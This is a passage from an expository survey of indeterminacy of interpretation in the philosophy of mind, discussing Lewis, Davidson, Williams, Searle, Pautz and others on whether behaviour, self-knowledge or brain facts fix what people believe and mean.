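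Lewis also granted that no interpretation may fit all the constraints perfectly, and that different compromises between the constraints may be equally good. His example was a compulsive thief with confused desires. Davidson had allowed for such ties in "Mental Events". The case of the teal scarf that Davidson called green is probably another such tie, since each account of it makes him wrong about something.

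Lewis made a further concession in 1983, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, when he gave up interpreting Karl in isolation from other people. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. In one faulty machine the same state doesn't have its usual effects, but we still say that the number is in the register, because that is the best interpretation of the model. Likewise, Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that counts as that belief in people generally. If several ways of interpreting people in general tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever they disagree. It may also be unclear which kind to compare Karl with, which Lewis counted as another source of indeterminacy.

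On a literal reading, Lewis accepted that more than one interpretation of a person can be correct. He disagreed with Davidson about how and to what extent this can happen.

### The credo

Lewis refused to concede that two interpretations could both fit every constraint perfectly and still give Karl different beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He said he had seen no convincing example, and that if you prove that the known constraints allow two such interpretations, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

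Lewis introduced this remark with the word "Credo", Latin for "I believe", so he knew he was declaring his confidence. Taken alone, the remark also makes his position impossible to refute, since he would take any successful objection to show only that his list was too short. Someone who believed that every sentence has exactly one correct translation could dismiss Quine in the same way.

An argument can be made on Lewis's behalf, though. He thought that the constraints define belief and desire, and people often follow rules that they cannot list. Suppose a woman writes down the rules of English grammar and finds that they permit "Him went home". She can reasonably conclude that she has left out a rule, because she was already sure that the sentence was wrong. Similarly, if the six constraints allowed an interpretation on which everyone who opens an umbrella secretly longs to be soaked, it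 would be reasonable to suspect that the list is missing a constraint.

The argument is only as strong as our certainty about the case. It works against wild interpretations, but nobody is certain whether Davidson misjudged the teal scarf. It also doesn't show what the missing constraint is. A rule to choose the right interpretation would be useless, so Lewis had to give his readers a constraint that they could state and that plausibly belongs to the ordinary idea of belief.

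### Twisting beliefs and desires together

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed that rationalization alone would permit absurd interpretations, because an interpreter can jointly change the beliefs and desires they attribute to a person in a way that no behaviour would reveal.

His proof uses a simplified model in which an interpretation gives Karl a probability and a value for every way the whole world might be. When Karl learns something, he discards the possible worlds it rules out and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. He then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Suppose two possible worlds differ in places Karl never observes, but he has exactly the same experiences and does exactly the same things in both. An interpreter could swap the two worlds' probabilities and values. Whatever Karl learns, he will keep both worlds or discard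 both, and he performs the same acts in each. The swap therefore changes neither the expected value of any act nor Karl's dispositions to act.

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) gives an example in which Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he wants the money and believes he lives in an ordinary universe. On the twisted explanation, he believes that the familiar world extends only a few hundred miles, with nothing beyond it, and he wants money in a world like that. The made-up numbers in the table show how both explanations predict the same choice.

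| Possible world | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Karl hits the seesaw in an ordinary universe | probability 0.49, value 10 | probability 0.01, value 0 |
| Karl hits the seesaw and nothing exists far away | probability 0.01, value 0 | probability 0.49, value 10 |
| Karl does nothing in an ordinary universe | probability 0.49, value 0 | probability 0.01, value 0 |
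| Karl does nothing and nothing exists far away | probability 0.01, value 0 | probability 0.49, value 0 |

On the ordinary interpretation, if Karl hits the seesaw, there is a 98% chance that he is in the ordinary universe, where the result is worth 10 to him. Hitting it is worth 0.98 × 10, or 9.8, and doing nothing is worth 0. On the twisted interpretation, there is a 98% chance that nothing exists far away, and the result is worth 10 to him in that case. Hitting the seesaw is again worth 9.8, so Karl hits it.

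Williams named this problem the bubble puzzle. Karl's bubble is whatever part of the world is enough to fix what he perceives and does. It might be as small as a windowless room, or it might reach the stars, if seeing a star makes the star itself part of his evidence. An interpreter could also give Karl no opinions about anything outside the bubble. If all these interpretations were correct, there would be no fact about whether anyone has ever thought about the early universe. This is much more indeterminacy than Davidson claimed.

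Williams also found a gap in Lewis's proof. The calculation above follows evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent performs it. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which considers what the act would bring about under each background condition, such as the universe being ordinary, and weights each result by how likely the agent thinks that condition is. Suppose that the interpreter swaps only the two worlds in which Karl hits the seesaw. The act is still worth 9.8 on the evidential theory. But Karl now thinks the two kinds of universe equally likely, so the act is worth only 0.5 × 10, or 5, on the causal theory. An option with a guaranteed value of 7 was worse than hitting the seesaw before the swap and is better afterwards, so on the causal theory the two interpretations predict different choices. Williams showed that the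 interpreter can avoid this by exchanging the two background conditions completely, as the table does, so the puzzle arises on either theory.

### Natural properties and "grue"

Lewis's list already included charity, which seems as if it should exclude the twisted Karl, since he does not seem to learn from experience as we do. But it is hard to say what counts as learning in the same way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about which generalisations past cases support. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. One person may conclude that all emeralds are green, and another that all emeralds are grue, in which case any that nobody examines before that date are blue. Both assume that unexamined emeralds are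 like examined ones, but one person compares them by whether they are green and the other by whether they are grue.

Lewis concluded that charity needs a distinction between more and less natural properties. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another. Having unit electric charge is perfectly natural, being green is less natural, and being grue is less natural still. Charity favours interpretations on which people think about the more natural properties. Other things being equal, someone who says that all emeralds are green believes that they are green, not that they are grue. Similarly, someone who seems to want a long life wants just that, rather than a life that is long unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case lasts an even number of weeks.

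The preference can be overridden. Lewis's example involves "quaddition", an operation invented by Saul Kripke that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 once the numbers are large enough. A pupil doing easy sums has done nothing to show which operation she intends, so by default she intends to add, because addition is more natural. She could still intend to quadd, but this would require positive evidence. For example, if she explicitly decided to take up quaddition to tease philosophers, her decision would fit badly with the view that she meant to add.

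Lewis thought that being natural is part of what makes a property something a person thinks about, so an interpretation that ignored naturalness would be mistaken. He did not mean that people happen to be interested in natural properties, as psychologists might discover, or that properties are natural because people are interested in them. In the same paper he used his view against Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any assignment of reference could make an ideal theory of the world true.

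Lewis did not yet have this remedy when he wrote his credo. According to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, most of the core of his philosophy was present in his earliest work, and natural properties were the big exception. He could fairly say that he had not invented them just to save his view of belief, because he also needed them to explain laws of nature and causation. But he had said that all his constraints must come from the platitudes of common sense, and it is less clear that natural properties belong to those. People do find it absurd to suppose that someone believes emeralds are grue, but the ranking of properties by how natural they are is philosophical theory. Lewis would have to say that the ranking makes explicit what people already assume.

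### Williams's most rational interpretation

In 2016 Williams remarked that it was hard to see how a preference for natural properties would apply to thoughts that aren't built from word-like parts. His own theory, set out in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), treats rationality as fundamental and uses it to explain the preference.

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation: Précis*, begins with perception and intention. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms, and it represents a temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. Similarly, on his account, a state of the visual system represents something round if its biological function is to occur in response to round things. The interpreter can therefore work out what a person perceives without assuming anything about her beliefs. The correct interpretation of her beliefs and desires is then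 the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Words get their meanings from beliefs by convention, as they did for Lewis.

Perception doesn't solve the bubble puzzle, because nobody perceives anything outside her own bubble. Williams therefore distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality means having consistent beliefs and choosing suitable means to one's ends, and the twisted Karl does both. Substantive rationality means responding to the reasons one has. Karl has plenty of reason to think that the universe continues beyond a few hundred miles, and none to think that it stops there. The twisted interpretation makes him less substantively rational, so it is incorrect.

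Pautz illustrates the idea with Sally, who steps out of the way of a rock someone has thrown at her. An interpreter could say that she believes the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will make it turn round. This interpretation explains her movement, but it gives her a belief that contradicts what she sees and a desire for pain she has no reason to have.

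The same idea explains why natural properties matter. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that a property like being grue cannot genuinely explain anything. A person who used such properties to make sense of her observations would be reasoning badly, so the most rational interpretation of her will avoid them. Imogen Dickie objects that this depends on natural properties actually explaining what the person observes. She imagines Sally seeing red balls turn upwards and taking this for a law, when a demon is hitting them with a tennis racket whenever it likes. Redness then explains nothing, but Dickie thinks Sally could still be thinking about a particular ball. Williams replies that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally reasons well from misleading evidence, and "red balls turn upwards" is still a better explanation of what she saw than any alternative that uses properties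 like being grue.

Williams's solution relies on facts about what is reasonable as well as physical facts, and he does not reduce the former to the latter. He therefore answers a slightly different question from whether physical facts alone settle what people believe.

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers doubts that the addition is necessary. He points out that people can perceive that two things are a metre apart. If thought gets the concept of a metre from perception, a person whose bubble extends 100 metres can think about something 200 metres away by combining shorter distances. Williams replies that an interpreter could use a twisted relation that agrees with "a metre apart" everywhere inside the bubble and differs from it outside. The person's visual system, and that of her ancestors, would have responded to both relations on the same occasions, so it is hard to see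 how the system's function could single out the ordinary one.

Chalmers also observes that we can easily imagine people who refuse to learn from experience, whereas we can hardly imagine people who cannot draw the simplest logical conclusions. He takes this as evidence that good inductive reasoning is not part of what makes beliefs the beliefs they are. But the people he has in mind behave oddly in ways an interpreter can see, and this is positive evidence against the default, like the pupil's announcement that she will quadd. Someone who believed in the bubble would never behave oddly, so the ease of imagining Chalmers's people doesn't show that the bubble interpretation could be correct.

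A more general difficulty is that rationality may not single out one interpretation. In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci note that philosophers disagree over whether a body of evidence can support more than one rational set of beliefs, and argue that theories like those of Lewis and Williams are in trouble on either view. Suppose that it can, and that two opinions about a distant galaxy are equally reasonable given everything Karl has perceived. If nothing he would ever do depends on which of them he holds, an interpreter cannot work out which one is his by choosing the interpretation that makes him most rational.

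### How Davidson could reply

Davidson did not need to defend the bubble interpretation, because even his version of charity, which Lewis thought too crude, counts against it. Davidson's interpreter tries to make Karl's beliefs true in her view, and she believes that the universe continues beyond the next few hundred miles. If Karl believed otherwise, he would be wrong about nearly everything far away, and his behaviour gives her no reason to think he is.

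He could treat the preference for natural properties in the same way. Interpreters find it simpler to think about green things than grue things, and they understand other people by finding them similar to themselves. The preference would then be one more norm that interpreters apply, alongside consistency and truth. Lewis would object that this reverses the explanation. He thought that interpreters are right to prefer green because it is objectively the more natural property.

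The difference would show with an interpreter who found grue simpler than green. According to Lewis, she would misinterpret us. Davidson could say that she would never have learned our language, since learners rely on sharing their teachers' sense of which things are alike. Among people who do understand one another, the two views recommend the same interpretations. Lewis's view has the advantage of explaining why the correct interpretation doesn't depend on who is interpreting, but it requires an objective ranking that covers everything from electric charge to arithmetic. Davidson could do without the ranking, but he would then have to rely on interpreters being similar to the people they interpret.

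Natural properties help with some of Davidson's examples but not others. They count against the reading on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome. Lewis discussed a similar case, in which an interpreter takes "Bruce", the name of a cat, to refer to a cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The cat is the better candidate because he has a natural boundary, where density and chemistry suddenly change. Davidson would presumably answer, as he did about Rome, that we prefer the ordinary reading because it is convenient. In the case of the teal scarf, the two candidate meanings of "green" differ only over a narrow range of shades, and neither is clearly more natural. In the case of the woman who picks up her umbrella, a desire to stay dry and a desire to return the umbrella to a colleague are both natural, so an interpreter needs some other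 way to tell which one moved her.

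## First-person knowledge and facts about the brain

The woman with the umbrella could presumably say that she was moved by a desire to stay dry, and she wouldn't have to watch her own behaviour to find out. This suggests that there was a fact about her desire all along, and that an interpreter who can't choose between two accounts of it has missed that fact. A scientist who examined her brain might find it too. Davidson has to show that her own knowledge and the facts about her brain add nothing to the interpreter's evidence, or that what they add doesn't decide between the interpretations.

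### Searle's objection

In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), the American philosopher John Searle argued that self-knowledge refutes Quine. The behavioural evidence that Quine allowed does not distinguish a speaker who means rabbit by "rabbit" from one who means undetached rabbit part. But Searle knew that he meant rabbit, so he concluded that Quine had left something out. In *Consciousness and Language* (2002), he described Quine's argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* of its own behaviourist premises, meaning that its conclusion is so absurd that at least one of them must be false.

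Davidson was not a behaviourist, but he thought that meaning must be public. According to *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a set of lecture notes, Searle turned the same argument against that requirement. Applied to Davidson's own example, the argument is that public evidence cannot settle whether a speaker is talking about Rome or about an area 100 miles south of it, but the speaker knows that she is talking about Rome, so meaning is not wholly public.

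In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory examines a further argument by Searle. If Quine's thesis were true, Searle wrote, "we would not even be able to understand its formulation". A reader can follow the story of the two linguists only by seeing that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" differs from translating it as "undetached rabbit part", and there would be no difference to see if no fact distinguished the meanings of the two English expressions.

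This argument is weaker than it looks. The two English expressions plainly differ, and people use them differently. Someone looking at a single rabbit will count one rabbit but many rabbit parts. Quine can accept this because, as *Objections to Quine and Davidson* points out, he denied only that some fact settles which of the two expressions matches the foreign word.

It is harder to say what fixes the meaning of the reader's own words. Quine thought we end such questions by taking our mother tongue at face value. Searle replied that a behaviourist has no right to do this, because on behaviourist principles "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy". Gregory answers for Quine that taking words at face value is a practical habit. On this view, we translate "rabbit" as "rabbit" because any other method would be tedious, and when Searle looks inward, all he finds is how readily he follows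 the habit. This may explain why people feel so sure of what they mean. But Searle was also talking about people who silently think about a rabbit, and they aren't translating anything.

Searle thought Quine went wrong at the start by asking how an observer could find out what someone means instead of asking what meaning is. Davidson connected the two questions through the exhaustion claim, that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a person means. Searle's certainty that he meant rabbit is a reason to reject that claim only if self-knowledge includes something a complete interpretation would leave out.

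### Davidson on knowing one's own mind

Davidson agreed that people usually know what they think without relying on evidence, and that they deserve more trust on the subject than anyone else. He called this first-person authority and tried to explain it in a 1984 paper of that name. Suppose Ann holds the sentence "The scarf is green" true, and she and Ben both know that she does. Each can conclude that she believes whatever the sentence means when she uses it. Ben has to work out what it means and may get it wrong, while Ann doesn't have to interpret herself. Ben also can't interpret her at all without presuming that she generally knows what her own words mean.

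Lepore and Ludwig found Davidson's explanation of first-person authority inadequate. Interpreters may have to assume that speakers know what they mean, but that doesn't explain why speakers do know it. The explanation also applies only to thoughts that people sincerely express, and people know a great deal about their own minds that they never put into words. A man at a dinner party may know that he wants to go home without saying so. Lepore and Ludwig thought that first-person authority was too basic to explain in terms of something else.

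Davidson doesn't need the explanation to succeed, because he needs to show only that first-person authority is compatible with indeterminacy. Gross uses the colour example to explain why Davidson thought it was. Suppose that Davidson, who calls the teal scarf green, insists: "By 'green' I mean green." An interpreter who thinks he misjudges the scarf will count this remark as true. So will an interpreter who thinks his word "green" also covers some bluish things, because this interpreter gives the word the same wide range both times it occurs in the remark. The interpreters agree that Davidson knows what he means but disagree about what he means, and his remark doesn't support either interpretation over the other.

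The reply is harder to make if he adds "and I don't mean green or bluish". An interpreter who gives "green" the wider range must also find an unusual reading for "bluish", or the addition will be false. Gross says in a note that Davidson would need to say more about statements of what a word does not mean.

Many people will still feel that only one interpreter can have described what was really in Davidson's mind, a feeling he blamed on a mistaken picture of thought. In this picture, an object before the thinker's mind determines what she is thinking, and nothing about the object is hidden from her. One of the interpreters would then have named the right object, and the thinker could tell which. Davidson denied that anything could meet both conditions. A city, for example, can determine what a thought is about, but people are often wrong about cities.

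### Lepore and Ludwig's case against the exhaustion claim

Lepore and Ludwig also argued that self-knowledge is inconsistent with the idea behind the exhaustion claim, which is that belief and meaning are purely theoretical concepts for organising evidence about behaviour. An interpreter who notes that a woman accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining has to know that it is raining, and he knows this from how things look and sound to him. He therefore applies psychological concepts to himself before he organises evidence about anyone's behaviour, so those concepts must have some content apart from that task.

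They argued more generally that rational agents know their own attitudes without inferring them from behaviour. An interpreter who is such an agent must recognise that the person he is interpreting also has her own way of knowing what she thinks. So if two interpretations fit everything he has observed, he must allow that one may be right and the other wrong.

Gross replies that these arguments fail to distinguish two claims. The first is that the evidence available to an interpreter fixes what a person believes. The second is that nobody can justifiably report what a person believes without relying on that evidence. The exhaustion claim implies only the first.

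The votes alone fix who has won an election, but a candidate can know that she has won because an official telephoned her, even if she hasn't seen a single ballot. Similarly, the interpreter's evidence might fix what the woman with the umbrella wants, although she can say what she wants without consulting any of it. The exhaustion claim requires only that her report, if correct, not contradict the result of interpreting her on all the evidence.

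Gross can use this distinction to answer the point about perception. The interpreter's evidence must not contain psychological concepts, but he may use such concepts while collecting it. All that matters is whether someone who has the evidence can work out from it what the speaker believes and means. It wouldn't matter if he had been born with the evidence or received it from a god.

Davidson thinks the argument about rational agents fails because it assumes what it needs to prove. The woman has her own way of knowing what she thinks, but this would make one interpretation right and the other wrong only if it gave her information missing from the complete evidence, which he denies.

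One objection is that people keep most of what they know about themselves private, so the interpreter never hears it. Gross answers that Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, including those she never utters, so neither silence nor lying can mislead him. This grants the interpreter a lot, because one who starts from non-psychological facts would first have to justify his claims about what she holds true. Gross concedes that lying would then be harder to set aside. He shows that people can know their own minds directly even if the exhaustion claim is true, so Searle cannot refute the claim just by pointing out that they do, but he does not try to prove it.

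### The rabbit and the squirrel

Lepore and Ludwig had another objection, which is harder to answer. Suppose two theories of a speaker's language are equally acceptable, but her sentence "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit in one and that Alpha is a squirrel in the other. If both theories were correct, the interpreter's own sentences "Alpha is a rabbit" and "Alpha is a squirrel" would have to mean the same. But he knows that "rabbit" and "squirrel" are not synonyms in his language, so at least one of the theories must be wrong, even if he can't tell which.

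Any real interpreter would soon find out whether she was talking about rabbits or squirrels, but a similar problem arises for the teal scarf. Suppose the scarf is bluish and not green. One theory implies that Davidson's sentence "The scarf is green" is true if and only if the scarf is green. The other implies that it is true if and only if the scarf is green or bluish. Together they imply that the scarf is green if and only if it is green or bluish, which is false. An interpreter who knows the scarf's colour cannot accept both theories as they stand. The two interpretations of "Rome" do not lead to this contradiction, because whenever the truth conditions given by one are met, so are those given by the other. Lepore and Ludwig would still object that the two interpretations give the sentence different meanings.

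Davidson had replied to a version of this argument by the philosopher Ian Hacking. He said that every theory of truth is for a particular language, and that it is a mistake to suppose an utterance belongs to only one language. On this view, his sentence about the scarf can be false in one language and true in another without contradiction. Lepore and Ludwig answered that if both theories describe his language equally well, his language is identical to two different languages, which is impossible.

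Gross thinks this answer misses Davidson's point. If it is indeterminate what a speaker's words mean, it should also be indeterminate which language he speaks, since languages differ in what their words mean. The speaker then has no single language that would have to be identical to both. Gross sees serious obstacles to working out this idea, but thinks anyone who accepts indeterminacy should accept it.

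Most people take it for granted that their neighbours speak the same language as they do, and they are usually right. Gross suggests that they thereby know what their neighbours' words mean, without working through the evidence as a radical interpreter would. If ordinary speakers can sometimes tell which interpretation is correct when a radical interpreter cannot, the natural conclusion is that the radical interpreter has too little evidence. To resist this conclusion, Davidson would have to say that ordinary speakers don't have this knowledge and just find it convenient to translate their neighbours' words into the same words of their own.

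This objection concerns what the interpreter knows about the words "rabbit" and "squirrel", and Gross argues that it doesn't depend on how the speaker knows her own mind. So critics who want to use self-knowledge against Davidson still have to say what information it provides.

### The feeling of thinking about a rabbit

Some philosophers answer that the information comes from conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes theories of "phenomenal intentionality", which use the felt side of mental life to explain how mental states come to be about things. Horgan and Tienson (2002) gave the example of hearing the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which a listener can take to be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. They held that the experience differs between the two readings even if the sound is the same,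 and that the difference lies in the thinking itself, not in any accompanying sound or image.

In a later paper with George Graham, they applied the idea to Quine's example. They wrote that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". If how a thought feels fixes what it is about, then a fact about experience determines which translation is correct, and the thinker knows this fact just by having the thought.

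The best argument for the view that the feeling of thought fixes what people believe and mean works by elimination. Pautz sets it out in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013). Its premises are that people believe and mean definite things, that the physical facts do not fix what these are, as Quine held, and that only the feeling of thought is left to fix them. Someone who argues this way agrees with Davidson that the physical facts fit more than one interpretation, but rejects his view that nothing else could decide between them. Graham, Horgan and Tienson, who defend the view, allowed that their position might amount to dualism.

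Pautz objects that they have not ruled out the alternatives. Physicalists have offered many answers to Quine, and nobody has shown that all of them must fail. A philosopher could also take it as a basic fact that some mental states have the contents they do. It is also not obvious that every belief has a definite content. Beliefs about electrons might not, and introspection seems a poor way to settle such a theoretical question.

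Pautz also tests the view with a hunter called Elmer, who sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal, says "Lo, a rabbit" and imagines eating it for dinner. He imagines a second community whose members have all the same sensations, images and habits of speech as Elmer's but lack any special feeling of thinking. The Elmer of this community would insist just as firmly that he was thinking about rabbits and not rabbit parts. It is hard to see why his thought would be any less definite than the first Elmer's, and if it isn't, definite thought doesn't require the special feeling. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, also find reason to doubt that feelings fix the content of any thoughts except perceptual ones.

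Unconscious beliefs are a further difficulty. While she was asleep, the woman with the umbrella still believed that umbrellas keep the rain off, though there was nothing it felt like to believe it. The post *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, on a philosophy blog, gives this as the main reason to reject the whole approach, because a theory of what mental states are about has to cover the unconscious ones too. Defenders can reply, as Pautz notes in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), that believing something is being disposed to judge it consciously. On this view, the sleeping woman has the belief because she would make that judgement if she woke up and the question arose.

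This reply works well for ordinary knowledge but less well for motives. Suppose the woman wants both to stay dry and to return the umbrella to her colleague. She would consciously acknowledge either desire if asked. But if she picked up the umbrella while thinking about a phone call, her dispositions to make conscious judgements do not reveal which desire moved her.

Defenders also have to say what the feeling of thinking depends on. It cannot be how people use words, since they hold that use does not determine content. Pautz argues that they must say it depends on the brain, and that they will need a vast number of special laws to connect brain states with contents. One law would link a certain pattern of neural firing to the thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125, rather than to a thought about quaddition or a similar operation, and nothing about the neurons would explain why the pattern goes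 with addition.

If only such laws connected thoughts with the rest of mental life, bizarre errors would be possible. Pautz imagines a man without language who sees a rock flying at his head, is afraid and ducks, while secretly judging that there is only a motionless red cube in front of him. Philip Goff, who defends the view, accepts that this could happen. Michelle Montague, another defender, holds that thoughts are necessarily connected with perception and action, which would rule out such a case. Pautz objects that she has no explanation of why these special feelings would be connected in this way.

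Pautz proposes to rely on sensory experience instead. He starts from a gap in Lewis's theory. Lewis's principle of charity matches Karl's beliefs to his evidence, but Karl's evidence depends on how things look and sound to him, and it is not clear how the physical facts determine that. Pautz treats the content of sensory experience as something no physical description captures, then uses Lewis's constraints to work out Karl's beliefs. Since Elmer's experience is of a whole rabbit, the most reasonable belief to attribute to him is about a rabbit.

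It is less clear that sensory experience can settle the case of the scarf. If the scarf looked greener to Davidson than to other people, that would support the view that he misjudges its colour. But it might look exactly the same to him and his friends, and they would then disagree only about whether to call that shade green. In that case, his experience would fit both interpretations.

### Sentences in the head

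Other philosophers look for the missing facts in the mechanisms that produce behaviour. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an unconscious inner language, distinct from any spoken language. On the version of his theory that Pautz discusses, to believe that it is raining is to have in one's "belief box" an inner sentence that means that it is raining. To want to stay dry is to have a suitable sentence in one's "desire box". Which box a sentence is in depends on what it does in the brain, not on where it is.

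If Fodor is right, only one of the two explanations of why the woman took her umbrella is correct, even if an observer can't tell which. Either a sentence about staying dry helped to move her arm, or a sentence about her colleague did. The theory can also explain how people keep their beliefs while asleep, since a sentence can stay in the belief box overnight.

To read the woman's mind from her brain, though, a scientist would have to know which sentences were in which box. On the version Pautz discusses, sentences belong in the two boxes if they typically combine to cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. To sort them, the scientist has to assume, as Davidson's interpreter does, that the woman mostly does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. The assumption is less of a problem here, provided something else has already fixed what the sentences mean,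 because the scientist then can't make up for a change in the belief by changing the desire.

The answer therefore depends on what gives inner sentences their meanings. Fodor thought that inner words get their meanings from their causal connections with things in the world. But whenever a rabbit causes an inner word to occur, so does an undetached part of a rabbit, so Fodor's account faces Quine's problem too. One contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* suggests that the visual system solves part of this problem because it has assumptions about the world built in. For example, if vision picks out things that move as a unit, the inner word is probably about whole rabbits.

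Pautz describes an imaginary planet where this sort of help is not available. Every black object there has a red object sealed inside it, and every white object has a green one. A rapid chemical process links the outer and inner colours. When a creature there looks at a black object, its brain state depends on both the black outside and the red inside. One can define a causal relation that connects the brain state with the black surface, and a barely different one that connects it with the red interior. The physical facts don't seem to show which relation matters. Pautz uses the example against causal theories of colour experience, but the same question applies to an inner word for a colour.

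Pautz also doubts that people believe whatever their inner sentences mean. In another of his examples, a man without language is devouring ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, a brain fault puts the sentence "this tastes horribly bitter and disgusting" in his belief box and a desire for disgusting food in his desire box. Together, the two sentences still make him eat, and his experience does not change. According to the inner sentence theory, he briefly has a crazy belief and a crazy desire. Pautz thinks the man obviously still believes that the ice cream tastes good, and that different symbols now play the role of that belief. A defender of Fodor could accept the strange result, since real mechanisms do break down. But anyone who shares Pautz's judgement is interpreting the man's inner sentences in light of his whole life, much as an interpreter does with spoken sentences.

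### Measurements of the brain

Even if nobody can read beliefs directly from the brain, brain science might still help us choose between interpretations. Davidson limited the interpreter to evidence that an observer could notice without instruments, and he said that the interpreter does not rely on "opening up his brain" to learn what someone means. Gross argues that this limit may exclude relevant evidence.

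He considers two theories of the English noun "drink". According to one, there are two nouns with the same spelling, one for drinks in general and another for alcoholic drinks. According to the other, there is a single noun for drinks in general, and listeners use the context to work out that a speaker has alcohol in mind. Scientists could investigate whether a person can lose one of the supposed nouns and keep the other, and whether the two depend on different areas of the brain. They could also look for the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is associated with extra effort in fitting meanings together, as when someone interprets a metaphor. Suppose that a man who has just had a shock points to a bar and says "I need a drink". If his listeners showed an N400, that would arguably favour the single-noun theory.

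Some philosophers would object that such findings concern how speakers process language and have no bearing on what their words mean. Lepore and Ludwig could not make this objection, because they held that each axiom in a correct theory corresponds to a separate ability of a competent speaker. Gross points out that ordinary tests for ambiguity might settle the question about "drink" without instruments. The example also suits brain evidence, because the theories recognise different numbers of nouns, and scientists can look for a matching number of separate abilities. The rival interpretations of "Rome" and "green" need not differ in this way, and Gross thinks it far from obvious that brain evidence could decide between them.

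Evidence of this kind also has to be interpreted. Nobody could have connected the N400 with the effort of understanding a metaphor without already knowing which sentences were metaphors. The evidence can still be useful. A doctor may develop a blood test by testing patients she has already diagnosed from their symptoms, and then use it on patients whose symptoms are unclear.

To develop a test like this, she needs clear examples of people with the illness and people without it. No scientist could find clear examples of people who use "Rome" for the area 100 miles south of the city, because everything an ordinary speaker says fits that interpretation too. The case of the scarf is more promising, because some people misjudge colours due to poor eyesight, while others have learned to use a colour word more widely than their neighbours do. If the brains of the two groups differed reliably, a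 scan might show which group Davidson belonged to. Lewis could treat this as settling what Davidson meant, just as he judged the faulty calculator by others of the same model.

Davidson could reply that if everything a person would ever say or do fitted both accounts, classifying that person by his brain would be a matter of choice. That reply relies on the exhaustion claim, and Davidson did not claim to know in advance how brains work. He accepted that people somehow use what they know about words and rules to process new sentences, but he denied that largely *a priori* reasoning could tell him in detail how they do it. Gross concludes that nobody can rule out the relevance of brain evidence without a compelling argument for the exhaustion claim.

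## Deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation

Suppose a scientist had everything anyone has proposed adding to the interpreter's evidence, including a complete record of the brain of the woman with the umbrella. The scientist would still have to infer from that record what the woman wants. She might deduce it, so that the conclusion could not be false if the record were true. She might generalise from earlier cases in which people with similar brains wanted to stay dry. Or she might accept whichever account of the woman best explains the record. Davidson did not sort his arguments this way in "Mental Events", but the division is useful because each kind of inference faces different obstacles.

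### Deducing a belief from behaviour

Deducing a belief from the non-psychological facts requires a premise that connects them, and a definition would supply one. If "believes that there is life on Mars" meant the same as some description of sounds and movements, anyone who observed those sounds and movements could deduce the belief. Davidson considered defining this belief as a readiness to say "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, but the definition failed because every repair added another psychological condition.

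The first such condition was that the man understand English. To remove it, the definer has to replace understanding with more behaviour, perhaps suitable answers to thousands of other questions. "Yes" is a suitable answer to "Is it raining?" if it is raining and the man has noticed. To avoid the word "noticed", the definer might require that light from the window reach the man's eyes, but people often look at a window while thinking about something else. Even if the definer solves this problem, the man might say "Yes" just to please the questioner, so the definer must also require that he want to tell the truth. But what a truthful man says depends on what he believes, so nobody can define this wish by his behaviour without mentioning his beliefs, and belief is what the definer set out to define.

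Davidson thought that attempts to define a belief in terms of behaviour fail in a systematic way. He added that even if someone found a description of behaviour that fitted everyone who believes there is life on Mars and nobody else, we would have no good reason to accept it. We know too much about how behaviour can fail to match thought to trust an exact rule connecting them.

The argument is suggestive but incomplete, and in 1970 Davidson claimed only that the failed definitions gave "hints". In the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Steven Yalowitz points out that a run of failures doesn't explain why success is impossible. Someone could always offer a longer definition and challenge the critics to find a counterexample. It is also not enough to say that each belief influences behaviour only together with others. Davidson acknowledged in 1995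 that measurements also depend on one another, and this does not stop physicists from stating laws about length.

Psychological terms are hard to define completely, even when the definition may use some other psychological terms. Yalowitz discusses one of Davidson's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*. A mountaineer wants to be rid of a second climber on his rope and believes that jiggling the rope would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he jiggles the rope without meaning to, and the other man falls. His belief and desire gave him a reason to jiggle the rope and also caused him to do it, but he did not do it on purpose. A definition of acting on purpose would also have to require that the belief and desire cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

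### What supervenience leaves open

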